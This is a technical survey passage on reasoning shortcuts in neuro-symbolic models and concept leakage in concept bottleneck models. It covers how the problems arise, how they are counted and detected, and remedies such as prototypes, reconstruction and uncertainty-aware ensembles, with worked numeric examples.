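Instead of counting shortcuts, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis for Abductive Learning and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, measure how strongly the rules restrict the concepts. Their knowledge complexity D is the average number of concept combinations that the label rules out:

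D = E_y[number of combinations c that contradict label y under the rules]

If there are C combinations in total, D can be at most C − 1, because the true combination always fits the label.

| Task | Combinations (C) | Knowledge complexity (D) | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving with three concepts, half of the images "stop" | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| XOR of two bits | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 2c₁ + c₂ | 4 | 3 | 3 |

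In the driving task, "stop" rules out two combinations and "go" rules out six, so the average is four. This average depends on the data as well as the rules, and would fall if there were more "stop" images.

Yang and colleagues define shortcut risk as the loss on the true concepts minus the training loss on the labels. They prove that if D is below C − 1 and the network can learn any function, some network has a label loss of zero and an arbitrarily large concept loss. The concept loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the true concept values, so it can grow without limit just because a wrong network becomes more confident in the same mistake. For example, the loss is 6.9 when p = 0.001 and 13.8 when p = 0.000001.

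The risk does have a limit if the network can't be arbitrarily confident, or if earlier training on annotated concepts keeps the probability of wrong values low. The expected risk is then at most

½ ln(C − D) + γ

where γ depends on the type of restriction. C − D is the average number of combinations that still fit once the label is known. It is 4 in the driving task, which contributes 0.69 to the limit, and 1 for 2c₁ + c₂, which contributes nothing. This agrees with the count, since both depend on how many combinations share a label. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, shortcut risk also fell as knowledge complexity rose.

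They also prove that abductive learning has a lower shortcut risk than methods based on the probabilistic sum. However, the two risks are calculated by subtracting different training losses. For the same network, the loss in abductive learning is at least as large, so the risk can be lower even though the concepts are no better. A more informative result is that abductive learning's risk stays small if its distance function usually selects the true concept values.

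He and Li (2025), in *A learnability analysis on neuro-symbolic learning*, connect the two approaches by turning each task into a constraint problem whose solutions are the concept assignments that fit the labels. The task is learnable if and only if this problem has exactly one solution. If there are several, the concept error that remains with unlimited data depends on how much the solutions disagree.

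Even without shortcuts, the rules can make some concepts easier to learn than others. Marconato and colleagues describe a task in which the label is the larger of two digits. If every label is equally common in the training set, 0 is the easiest digit to learn, because the larger digit is 0 only when both are. If the digits are equally common instead, 9 is easier to learn, because 19% of pairs have the label 9 and only 1% have the label 0. Average concept accuracy can hide such differences.

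### When the system also learns the rules

So far, the rules have been fixed and correct. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) study systems that learn both the concepts and the rules from labels. Such a system can learn wrong concepts, wrong rules or both, as long as the errors cancel out on the training data. Bortolotti and colleagues call this a joint reasoning shortcut.

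In their example, the system has to decide whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. The training set contains pairs in which both digits are even, both are odd, or the first is odd and the second even. It contains no pairs with an even digit first and an odd digit second. A network can solve the task by reducing each digit to 0 if it is even and 1 if it is odd. This is already a shortcut, because the concept is supposed to be the digit itself. A system that learns its own rule can then simply subtract:

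| Pair | Learned concepts | Correct label | Given rule: (c₁ + c₂) mod 2 | Learned rule: c₁ − c₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even, even | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Odd, odd | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Odd, even | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Even, odd (not in the training set) | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The given rule still works for the new pairs, even with the wrong concepts. The learned rule outputs −1, which is not a possible label. A person could easily read "c₁ − c₂" but could not tell from the training results that it was wrong.

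A system that also learns the rules can go wrong in many more ways. For a version of this task with digits from 0 to 4, Bortolotti and colleagues count 64 shortcuts if the rule is given and about 100,000 if the system learns it. The second count is higher even though it uses a more lenient definition of correctness. Learned concepts have no names until someone compares them with annotations, so a system that only reorders or renames them still counts as correct if its rules compensate.

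The theorem about deterministic shortcuts also applies to joint shortcuts. Under similar assumptions, a task with no deterministic joint shortcuts has no joint shortcuts at all. In experiments by Marconato and colleagues, however, joint shortcuts often affected trained models severely, and common remedies for ordinary shortcuts did not work against them. Models often learned rules much simpler than the true ones. The researchers add that annotating the concepts can make them accurate without making the rules correct.

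### Shortcuts in trained networks

The theory shows only what a network could learn, so researchers have to compare its concept values with annotations to find out which concepts it learned. Marconato and colleagues report that systems trained on BDD-OIA can predict the actions accurately and satisfy the rules even when they confuse pedestrians with red lights.

Concept values can also be wrong for reasons other than a shortcut. Some concepts in street scenes are rare or hard to see, so even a network trained on concept annotations would make mistakes.

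In 2024, researchers released rsbench, a collection of tasks for measuring shortcuts under the same conditions. It includes digit arithmetic, puzzles about geometric shapes and two driving tasks. Both neuro-symbolic and purely neural models often learned poor concepts on these tasks.

For results published in August 2026, Xu trained networks on rsbench's arithmetic tasks with handwritten digits, ten times per task, and looked for inputs on which a network misread a digit but still got the right answer. Xu found 94 such cases in 40,000 evaluations, all of them multiplications with the result 0. If one digit is a 0, the network can misread the other as anything without changing the product. A single misread digit always changes a sum, so two errors would have to cancel out for the answer to be right.

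To check this explanation, Xu changed the rule so that 7 took over the role of 0, and all the shortcuts moved to 7. In another test, each of the two digits had its own network, and all 101 shortcuts in multiplication were again at the digit 0.

These cases are less serious than the swap of pedestrians and red lights. They make up only 0.2% of the evaluations, and random misreadings could account for about two thirds of them. Xu calculated that 6.2 cases would occur per training run if each network misread digits at its usual rate, independently of the other digit. The actual number was 9.4. The remaining cases suggest that training does not correct errors that leave the label unchanged.

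A less restrictive rule led to many more errors. Xu also trained 20 models on synthetic inputs, using a rule from rsbench about two objects, each with a colour, shape, material and size. The models made 20,223 concept errors that left the label unchanged. In every case, a relabelling of values that respects the rule could turn the true concepts into the predicted ones. Xu had already proved that the rule allows no other kind of label-preserving error.

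Marconato and colleagues list many benchmark studies that found shortcuts, but they consider it hard to estimate how often shortcuts occur in real applications. For example, they say researchers have not yet tested for shortcuts on ROAD-R, a large dataset of real road scenes with logical constraints.

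## How wrongly learned concepts are detected and prevented

Developers can check for reasoning shortcuts before training, because the number of shortcuts depends largely on the rules and on which combinations of concepts the data contain. After training, they can compare the network's concept values with human annotations or with those from other networks. Remedies add information that the labels lack, such as annotations, further rules or a requirement that the image can be reconstructed from the concepts. Several work well on handwritten digits, but none has yet prevented all shortcuts on real driving data.

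### Counting shortcuts before training

With k yes-or-no concepts, there are (2^k)^(2^k) maps from true to learned values. That is 256 maps for two concepts, about 17 million for three and about 1.8 × 10^19 for four, so a program can check them one by one only when there are very few concepts.

The tool countrss, part of the rsbench collection, represents each map as a table of zeros and ones that shows which predicted value stands for which true value. It then writes a logical formula that is true only of the tables that preserve the labels. An approximate counting program estimates how many solutions the formula has, and the number of shortcuts follows from that count. According to Marconato and colleagues, the estimate lies within a chosen margin of the exact count with a chosen probability. The tool assumes that the network processes separate objects separately, because the formula would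 otherwise be far too large.

Sometimes developers only need to know whether any shortcut exists. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino describe a procedure for this in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*. In their example, a network has to learn the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3 from two facts: the 0 and the 3 add up to 3, and so do the 1 and the 2. Each digit must get a different value. Eight mappings fit:

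| Values given to 0 and 3 | Possible values for 1 and 2 |
|---|---|
| 0 and 3 | 1 and 2, or 2 and 1 |
| 3 and 0 | 1 and 2, or 2 and 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 and 3, or 3 and 0 |
| 2 and 1 | 0 and 3, or 3 and 0 |

One of the eight mappings is correct and the other seven are shortcuts. If the developers require the network to read a 1 as 1, it must also read a 2 as 2. It can still swap the 0 and the 3, so two mappings remain. The paper's introduction gives the number as four, but its appendix correctly gives two. Four would be right if different digits could share a value, but then there would have been 16 mappings at the start. Also requiring the network to read a 0 as 0 leaves only the correct mapping.

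The procedure gives the rules to a solver for answer set programming, a kind of logic programming suited to search problems. The solver then searches for any mapping other than the correct one that fits the rules. If it finds none, the rules allow no one-to-one shortcut. If it finds one, a repair algorithm fixes a value that the shortcut gets wrong and runs the search again. Every round removes at least one shortcut, so a task with k shortcuts needs at most k rounds.

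A simpler test would be to swap two values at a time and check whether the rules still hold, but this can miss shortcuts. Suppose the rules only require the second and third of three digits to each be one more than the digit before, counting 0 as the number after 2. A network that reads 0 as 1, 1 as 2 and 2 as 0 would satisfy these rules, but swapping any two values would break them.

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino also prove how hard these problems are in the worst case:

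- Deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. One wrong mapping is enough to prove that shortcuts exist and is easy to check, but there is no known short proof that none exist.
- Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, like the counting problem behind the probabilistic sum.
- Finding the smallest sufficient set of repairs from a given list is NP-hard.

In their tests on eight tasks, the search took about half a second or less. Four tasks involving digits had between one and 35 shortcuts each, and requiring one-to-one mappings removed all the shortcuts in two of these tasks. For the BDD-OIA driving task, the search reached its limit of 10,000 mappings. The researchers had replaced the dataset with a handful of synthetic examples, so the full data might rule out some of these mappings. Repairing this task took 21 added constraints, as many as it has concepts, which comes close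 to supplying all the answers by hand.

### Checking a trained network

The most direct check is to annotate some images with the correct concept values and measure how often the network's predictions match. A table of true against predicted values, called a confusion matrix, also shows which concepts the network mixes up.

Concept collapse measures how far the network merges different concepts. If m is the number of possible values and the network ever outputs only p of them, then

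collapse = 1 − p/m

In the XOR example from the previous section, one shortcut used only two of the four combinations, 00 and 01, so its collapse was 0.5. The shortcut that swapped 0 and 1 used all four, so its collapse was 0 even though every bit was wrong. A low collapse therefore doesn't show that the concepts are right.

Developers with few annotations can train several networks to high label accuracy and check whether their concept values agree. If a task has many shortcuts, different networks will probably find different ones. To measure disagreement on an image, developers average the networks' probabilities and calculate the entropy of the average, which rises as the probability is spread more evenly. If one network is certain that an object is a red light and another is certain that it is a pedestrian, the average is 0.5 for each and the entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69. If both are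 certain of the same answer, the entropy is 0.

When all the networks predict the labels perfectly but disagree on the concepts, the task must have shortcuts, since at most one of the conflicting answers can be right. If the networks agree, they may still all have learned the same shortcut because it was easier to learn than the correct concepts.

### More examples, more tasks and more rules

The simplest remedies make the labels depend more closely on the concepts. In the previous section's digit example, 60 maps fit the pairs 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 left only the correct map, because the first new pair fixes the value of 5, which determines the other digits. Either new pair alone would leave six maps.

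Developers can also train the network on several tasks that use the same concepts. Marconato and colleagues consider adding a second label to each of the two original pairs. If this label shows whether the first digit is larger, shortcuts remain, such as reading 4 and 5 as 3 and 6, and 3 and 2 as 4 and 1. They recommend the product instead and state that only the correct map gives both the right sums and the right products. This overlooks that neither a sum nor a product changes when two digits trade places. A network can read the 4 as 5 and the 5 as 4 and still get 9 and 20. Four maps fit, but the comparison and the product together leave only one:

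| Information in training | Maps that fit |
|---|---|
| The two sums | 60 |
| Sums, and no two digits may share a value | 36 |
| Sums, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| Sums and products | 4 |
| Sums, products and whether the first digit is larger | 1 |
| Sums, and the additional pair 5 + 5 = 10 | 6 |
| Sums, and both additional pairs | 1 |

Additional tasks require additional labels, and for many real problems it isn't obvious which second task would remove the shortcuts.

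A third option is to add rules. To keep the driving network from confusing pedestrians with red lights, Marconato and colleagues suggest a rule that red and green lights cannot both be lit. When a pedestrian crosses at a green light, a network that has swapped the two concepts outputs both "red light" and "green light", which breaks the rule. This works only if the network already recognises green lights. Otherwise it can output "no green light" for that image and keep the swap, because the stopping rule does not use that concept. Some tasks also cannot take extra rules. Adding one to addition, for example, would make it a different operation.

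### Annotations and prototypes

Concept supervision addresses the problem directly, but it is expensive, and a flexible enough network can learn the right values for every annotated combination of concepts while still using a shortcut for the others. In the worst case, developers would have to annotate every combination, which is impractical for a task as large as BDD-OIA. A network that processes each object separately needs far fewer annotations because, for example, what it learns about a digit in one pair applies to every other pair.

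Prototypes make a few annotations go further. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, train a network to turn each image into a vector and average the vectors of the annotated examples of each concept. This average is the concept's prototype. If z is the vector of a new image and m_c the prototype of concept c, the image shows c with probability

p(c | x) = exp(−‖z − m_c‖²) / Σ_j exp(−‖z − m_j‖²)

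If an image's squared distance is 1 from the "red light" prototype and 3 from the "pedestrian" prototype, the probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12.

The network still learns from labels and rules, but the prototypes affect every update. Andolfi and Giunchiglia prove that an update gives more weight to prototypes that are already close to the image's vector. So an image that resembles the annotated pedestrians is drawn mainly towards "pedestrian", even if the rules treat pedestrians and red lights alike. In an ordinary network, an update on an unannotated image depends only on the rules and the label. They also show that one annotated example per concept value can rule out as many shortcuts as annotating every occurrence, if the images of each value form a separate cluster.

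They compared prototypes with other remedies on MNIST-EvenOdd, an addition task whose training set contains only certain pairs of even digits and of odd digits. One competing remedy was reconstruction, described below. Another was entropy maximisation, which rewards a network for using all the concept values about equally often. The third was to annotate every 4 and every 9. The scores are F1 scores for digit recognition, which combine precision and recall and reach 1 if every digit is right:

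| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Reconstruction | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Entropy maximisation | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Every 4 and 9 annotated | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| All three together | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Prototypes, one annotated image per digit | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Perfect recognition of only 4 and 9 would have given a score of 0.2, so DeepProbLog did not reliably learn even the annotated digits. Prototypes were the only remedy that worked with all three systems. They also did better than first training the network on the same ten images along with over 150 altered copies, which gave DeepProbLog a score of 0.55.

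Prototypes work less well when some concept values have no annotated example. In a puzzle about coloured shapes, DeepProbLog's score fell from 0.94 to 0.65 with one such value and to 0.42 with two.

In *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026), Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues combine prototypes with a stored list of concept assignments that satisfy the rules. For each training image, their method gives more weight to assignments that match the prototypes and trains the network towards the weighted average. On MNIST-EvenOdd, it recognised 96% of digits, compared with 85% for semantic loss with prototypes, for which Andolfi and Giunchiglia had reported 98%. The 85% result varied by 17 percentage points between runs, which Galván-López and colleagues attribute to runs that ended in shortcuts. One annotated image per digit therefore does not reliably prevent shortcuts.

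### Reconstruction and separate processing

Reconstruction adds a second network that redraws the image from the concept values. If the first network reads both 2 and 5 as 4, the concept values don't show the second which digit to draw, so the loss rises. This discourages collapse without annotations. But a network that gives every digit a different wrong value loses no information, and the second network can learn to draw a 5 whenever it receives a 6. In the example with two sums, ruling out shared values still leaves 35 of the 59 shortcuts. Reconstruction is also impractical for street scenes, because the networks would first have to separate a pedestrian from everything else in the image.

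Contrastive learning has a similar effect and is easier to train. It rewards the network for giving the same concepts to two slightly altered copies of an image and different concepts to different images. Smoothing penalizes very confident concept values, but it doesn't rule out a network that gives two readings a probability of 0.5 each when both lead to the right label.

Processing objects separately prevents the network from attributing one object's properties to another. In the XOR task, this reduced the number of shortcuts from 15 to one. The method needs no concept annotations, but in a photograph of a street, an object detector must first find the objects, and detectors make mistakes. It also would not prevent the network from swapping pedestrians and red lights, since a network that receives only the pedestrian can still label it a red light.

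### Changing how the rules train the network

Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, write the rules as a matrix in which each column stands for one statement or its negation. Multiplying this matrix by the network's outputs shows how strongly each rule is violated, and training reduces the violations. They argue that linking outputs directly to statements makes it harder for the network to satisfy a rule by treating statements as only partly true.

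They tested the method on the digits 0 to 4, starting with four sums and adding more. NeurASP is an earlier system that trains networks with answer set programming. The table shows the percentage of digits recognised:

| Sums in training | Matrix method | NeurASP | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3, 2 + 4 | 41.1% | 41.0% | 0.2% |
| The same plus 0 + 2 | 68.3% | 41.1% | 0.2% |
| The same plus 0 + 2 and 0 + 3 | 80.1% | 91.5% | 0.2% |
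| The same plus 0 + 2 and 0 + 4 | 81.8% | 99.4% | 0.2% |
| The same plus 0 + 2, 0 + 3 and 0 + 4 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 0.2% |

The first four sums determine only the digits 0 and 1, and a network that reads just those two correctly gets about 40% of digits right. Most of the improvement came from the added sums, since NeurASP did just as well when given all of them. The matrix method also received more information than addition provides. For the sum 5, its rule specifies the pair 2 and 3, while addition also allows 1 and 4.

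When the training set includes 0 + 2, only the correct map fits, because the 0 is known, so the 2 follows, and then the 3 and the 4. The matrix method still reached only 68% and NeurASP 41%, so a task without shortcuts can produce wrong concepts if training stops short of the best solution. DeepProbLog's 0.2% is far worse than guessing and didn't change when the ambiguity was removed, so shortcuts alone can't explain it.

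The matrix method had a clearer advantage on a different problem. The network received no labels for the digit 6, only the rule that an image shows a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. A network can satisfy this rule by never calling an upside-down image a 9. DeepProbLog, NeurASP and semantic loss satisfied the rule this way in more than 93% of cases but recognised no 6s. The matrix method recognised 92% of them, and another system, DeepStochLog, recognised 98%. On a second set of handwritten digits, the matrix method recognised only 42% of the 6s. Takemura and Inoue did not test it on photographs.

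### Results on real driving data

Marconato and colleagues' overview from August 2026 lists which remedies researchers have tried on BDD-OIA:

| Remedy | Main cost | Prevented all shortcuts on BDD-OIA? |
|---|---|---|
| Concept supervision | Many annotations | No |
| Prototypes | A few annotations per concept | No |
| Pseudo-labels from abductive learning | Search during training | No |
| Entropy maximisation | Very low | No |
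| Added rules | Expert knowledge | Not tested |
| Several tasks | Labels for every task | Not tested |
| Reconstruction | A second network | Not tested |
| Contrastive learning | Altered copies of images | Not tested |
| Smoothing | Very low | Not tested |
| Separate processing of objects | Object detection | Not tested |

"No" means that shortcuts remained, though the remedy may still have helped. For prototypes, Andolfi and Giunchiglia annotated 126 driving images with all 21 concepts. This reduced collapse in DeepProbLog from 0.82 to 0.35 and raised the F1 score for the concepts from 0.08 to 0.16. Pretraining on the same images instead gave an F1 score of only 0.05. The network with prototypes used a wider range of concept values, but most of its concepts were still unreliable, so an explanation that cites "pedestrian" or "red light" would need checking against the image.

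Street scenes are hard for the prototype method because it assumes that images of the same concept form clusters. Handwritten 7s look similar, but a concept such as "obstacle in the lane" covers many different objects, and a street image usually shows several concepts at once.

### Networks that report their own doubt

If developers can't remove a shortcut, they can try to make the network uncertain about the affected concepts. Ordinary systems are often very confident in wrong concept values, so users can't tell which ones to distrust.

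*BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* introduces bears, a method that measures uncertainty by how much networks disagree. It trains several concept extractors, usually five to ten, and rewards them for finding different solutions. One might call both pedestrians and red lights "red light", while another calls both "pedestrian". When the car meets either, the averaged output is 0.5 for "pedestrian" and 0.5 for "red light". The car still stops correctly, because each extractor would have stopped it. A passenger would learn that there was either a pedestrian or a red light, since the label "stop" cannot distinguish between them. Both extractors recognise green lights, so the averaged output for a green light is close to 1.

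Developers can also use this uncertainty to decide which concepts to annotate first. In the paper's experiments, choosing annotations this way worked better than relying on the confidence of a single ordinary network. However, developers who use bears have to train and run several networks.

A single network with independent concepts often can't express this kind of doubt. Marconato and colleagues illustrate the problem with XOR, using an example from van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*. Suppose the images show a 1 and a 0, so the label is 1. A network that can't tell which digit is which should give a probability of 0.5 each to "1, 0" and "0, 1". If the two concepts are independent, each digit gets a probability of 0.5 for either value, and all four combinations have a probability of 0.25:

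| Combination | XOR | Appropriate doubt | Independent concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The probability of the correct label falls from 1 to 0.5. Training penalizes this, so it pushes the network towards certainty about one reading, which may be the wrong one. Similarly, if a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light, and the two are treated as independent with a probability of 0.5 each, "stop" has a probability of only 0.75. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that, for most sets of rules, the independence assumption prevents networks from representing uncertainty about shortcuts.

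*Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (April 2025) defends the independence assumption. It argues that the conclusions of an earlier paper, *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024), depend on a non-standard version of semantic loss that omits negative examples. In its experiments, independence helped learning by preventing the network from settling too early on one of several permitted answers. The paper appeared three months before the one with the XOR argument and mainly concerns how well networks learn. It doesn't change the calculation in the table, which holds for any training loss. Independence may therefore be useful for training but unsuitable for reporting uncertainty.

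Neuro-symbolic diffusion models, which van Krieken and others published in 2026, drop the assumption without needing several networks. The model starts with every concept hidden and reveals the values step by step, basing each step on the values already revealed. In the XOR example, it can first reveal the left digit as 0 or 1 with equal probability and then make the right digit the opposite. Each step treats the concepts it reveals as independent, so existing methods for calculating with rules still work, but the full sequence can represent "one or the other, but not both". Training rewards the model for restoring hidden concepts and labels and for spreading probability over different concept values. Marconato and colleagues report that these models match or exceed bears in how well their confidence reflects their accuracy, and in concept accuracy on data unlike the training set.

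## How concept values can carry information their names do not declare

A concept value can be true and still contain more information than its name suggests. Suppose a network outputs 0.97 for "red light" in some images and 0.91 in others. Both values indicate a red light, but the next stage may treat them differently. Leakage is information in the predicted concept values beyond what the true concept values contain. If the next stage uses it, a list of concepts no longer fully explains the conclusion.

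### A red light at 0.91 and at 0.97

At some red lights a police officer waves the cars through, so the right label is "go". Suppose the concept list has no entry for police officers. If developers train the concept extractor together with a neural network that predicts the label, the two can settle on this arrangement:

| Image | Value of "red light" | Displayed explanation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
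| Red light | 0.97 | Red light: yes | Stop |
| Red light and officer | 0.91 | Red light: yes | Go |
| No red light | 0.02 | Red light: no | Go |

The label predictor has learned to stop the car only if the red-light value is above 0.94. All three decisions are right, and all three concept values are right once rounded. The penalty for inaccurate concept values hardly discourages this, since the usual loss, −ln p, is 0.03 for a value of 0.97 and 0.09 for 0.91. But the passenger sees "red light: yes" both when the car stops and when it drives on.

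A fixed rule largely prevents this. When there is no pedestrian, the driving rule's probabilistic sum gives "stop" a probability of 0.97 or 0.91, and the car stops in both cases. To make the car go, the network would have to output less than 0.5 for a red light in plain view, and anyone who compared that value with the image would notice.

The sum can still favour "stop" when both concepts round to "no", for example when both values are 0.4. A network could learn to output this pair for a fallen branch. Developers can prevent this by applying the rule to rounded values.

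If the system learns its rules, what the rules can contain determines whether they can use information that the concept names don't declare. A decision tree can learn the condition "red light above 0.94" if it receives probabilities, but not if it receives only yes-or-no values, and a reader of the tree could at least see the odd threshold. In systems that write or select a rule for each input, undeclared information can also influence the choice of rule.

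A neural label predictor is the least constrained. It can add up slight differences in dozens of concept values, so there may be no single threshold to find.

### What rounding changes

Rounding turns both 0.91 and 0.97 into 1. The label predictor can no longer detect the officer, and the car stops.

Combinations of yes-or-no values can still carry some hidden information. The network could output "green light: yes" whenever it detects an officer, and a learned predictor could treat this as permission to go. But that value would be false, so developers would find it by comparing a sample of values with human annotations. The same check would miss information hidden in the difference between 0.91 and 0.97.

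Alshami and colleagues measured almost no leakage on any of their three datasets in hard models, which pass on rounded values. Rounding removed both the leakage and the accuracy that depended on it, which is why these models got so few labels right on PartImageNet.

### Early experiments

Researchers first noticed leakage in jointly trained models, where training the concept extractor to reduce the label error encourages it to include extra information. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed that leakage also occurs when the extractor is not trained on the label error.

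In one experiment, researchers trained a network on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", using handwritten digits from which they had removed every 4 and 5, so the true value of both concepts was always "no". They then froze this network and trained a second one to predict whether a digit was odd or even from the first network's two concept probabilities. The second network was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

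The concept extractor had learned nothing about odd and even numbers. Its probabilities still varied from image to image, because they depend on how far an image is from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". The values for "is a 4" correlated (−0.72) with each image's position along the main direction in which the images differ, and that position alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy.

Mahinpei and colleagues warn that even if a model's probability for "increased tremors" predicts Parkinson's disease well, doctors can't conclude that tremors themselves do, because the probability may also reflect other properties of the measurements.

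In another experiment, the concept list was incomplete. The label was "yes" if at least two of three independent concepts were present, but the bottleneck had only two of them. When those two disagree, the label depends on the third, so the best possible AUC from their true values alone is 0.875. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.) The jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999. Each of its two concept values also predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75, where chance would be 0.5. Adding an unnamed unit for the missing concept didn't solve the problem, because the unit did not reliably learn that concept.

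Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe a trade-off that also appears in later work. Training the label predictor on predicted probabilities instead of true concept values improves label predictions, but it makes the concept values less accurate and manual corrections less useful. They attribute this to incomplete concept lists and concept predictors that are too simple. Their remedies include rounding, a side channel for missing information, and a predictor in which each concept can depend on others.

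### Measuring leakage

Alshami and colleagues use a score that Parisini and others proposed in 2025. For concept i, with true value c_i, predicted value ĉ_i and label y, it is

CTL_i = max(0, I(ĉ_i; y)/H(y) − I(c_i; y)/H(y))

CTL stands for concept-to-label leakage. H(y), the entropy of the label, measures how uncertain the label is, and I, the mutual information, measures how much of that uncertainty a concept value removes. A model's score is the average over its concepts.

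Suppose half of the images in the police officer example show a red light, and an officer is present in half of those. "Stop" is right for a quarter of all images, so the label's entropy H(y) is 0.81 bits. Knowing the true value of "red light" removes 0.31 bits of this uncertainty. Knowing the predicted value, which is 0.97, 0.91 or 0.02, determines the label and removes all 0.81 bits. The score is (0.81 − 0.31)/0.81, or about 0.62. If the predicted values are rounded to 0 or 1, the score is 0.

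Skirzyński and colleagues calculated the score for four types of model on a synthetic task, in which a network sorts drawings of robots into two kinds by features such as the shape of their heads and feet. They also measured how much more two predicted concepts reveal about each other than the true values do:

| Model | Basis of the label prediction | Concept-to-label leakage | Leakage between concepts |
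|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | One number per concept | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | One vector per concept | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | One random vector per concept | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based bottleneck | The image, until someone corrects a concept | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The scores come from one training run per model, so small differences mean little. The two models that use vectors leaked most, as expected, since a vector can hold more extra information than a single number.

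The energy-based model's low score is misleading. The model predicts the label directly from the image, so training does not reward putting extra information into the concept values, and displaying those concepts would not explain the label.

A high score can also mislead, because a model may not use the information its concept values carry. The training robots had only six of the ten foot shapes, and each of the six was a concept, so the correct value of all six was "no" for a robot with an unfamiliar foot shape. A separately trained classifier could still tell pointed from flat feet with 99% accuracy from the embedding model's vectors for these concepts, but the model's own label predictor made little use of this information.

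The score also covers only one concept at a time. Suppose "red light" and "pedestrian" each take the value 0.91 or 0.97 at random, but an officer is present exactly when the two values differ. Neither value alone indicates whether an officer is present, so both scores miss the leak.

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) measures this information using accuracy instead of entropy. It trains one classifier on the exact concept values and another on the rounded ones, and the difference in their accuracy shows how much information rounding removes. It also compares the model's label accuracy with that of a classifier trained on the concept values the model displays. For a standard bottleneck, this second gap was 3.61 percentage points in one setting, though according to the paper, some of it may come from training the two predictors differently.

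### Why concept training leaves room for leakage

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective, which requires the internal value z_j to be sufficient for predicting concept c_j but doesn't require it to exclude other information. In the worst case, z_j could encode the entire image, so limiting how many values the model passes on doesn't limit how much information they contain. In principle, the first digits of a number with enough decimal places could mean "red light" and the rest could describe the street.

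This also makes corrections ambiguous. If a passenger sets "red light" to "yes", the system has to choose a number for z_j, and many numbers mean "yes". A probability of exactly 1 would require an infinite z_j, so developers commonly use the 95th percentile of the values seen in training for "yes" and the 5th percentile for "no".

In the police officer example, the 95th percentile might correspond to 0.97. A passenger who correctly confirms the red light then raises the value from 0.91 to 0.97. This makes the decision worse, because the car now stops although the officer is waving it through.

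Almudévar and colleagues add a penalty for anything in z_j that the concept does not predict. For yes-or-no concepts, and leaving out constant factors, training minimises

label error + β · concept error + γ · Σ_j (z_j − t_j)²

where t_j is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. This pulls the values for all red lights towards the same number. The model also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each z_j. On this scale, probabilities of 0.97 and 0.91 correspond to about 3.5 and 2.3, so noise of that size would often hide the difference.

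How well this works depends on the weight γ. When Alshami and colleagues tested the method on PartImageNet, it got 72% of labels right. The true concept values allow only about 12% accuracy on that dataset, so the method's concept values must have carried a great deal of other information.

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a related penalty and reports reduced leakage on three datasets. It also concludes that leakage harms the use of concepts far more than their detection, which makes high concept accuracy weak evidence against leakage.

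### Correcting concepts as a test

If a label depends only on what the concepts mean, replacing wrong values with true ones should usually improve it. Skirzyński and colleagues tested this on two real datasets. For each, they trained one model on human annotations and another on concept scores from the vision-language model CLIP, and then replaced the predicted values with the true ones:

| Dataset | Source of concept annotations | Correct labels before corrections | After correcting all concepts |
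|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Clinicians | 69.0% | 83.8% |
| Skin lesions | CLIP | 69.7% | 68.8% |
| 25 bird species | People | 39.6% | 70.6% |
| 25 bird species | CLIP | 84.8% | 44.5% |

The CLIP model had the highest accuracy on the birds before corrections, but replacing its concept scores with the true values nearly halved that accuracy. Its correct labels must therefore have depended on information in its concept scores other than the concepts themselves. The bird results come from a single training run, but the difference is very large.

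Supplying true concept values can lower accuracy even without leakage, if a concept's score tracks something other than the named concept. For example, if CLIP's score for "red wing" tracks red backgrounds, a true value for "red wing" will mislead the label predictor, even if the score contains nothing else. To separate this cause from leakage, Skirzyński and colleagues also replaced the robot models' concept values with the models' own answers, rounded to yes or no, which removes the exact numbers but leaves every answer unchanged. With concepts annotated by CLIP, rounding lowered the simplest model's accuracy by 11.3 percentage points on the robots concerned, compared with 14.7 points when they supplied true values. Most of the drop therefore came from losing the exact numbers.

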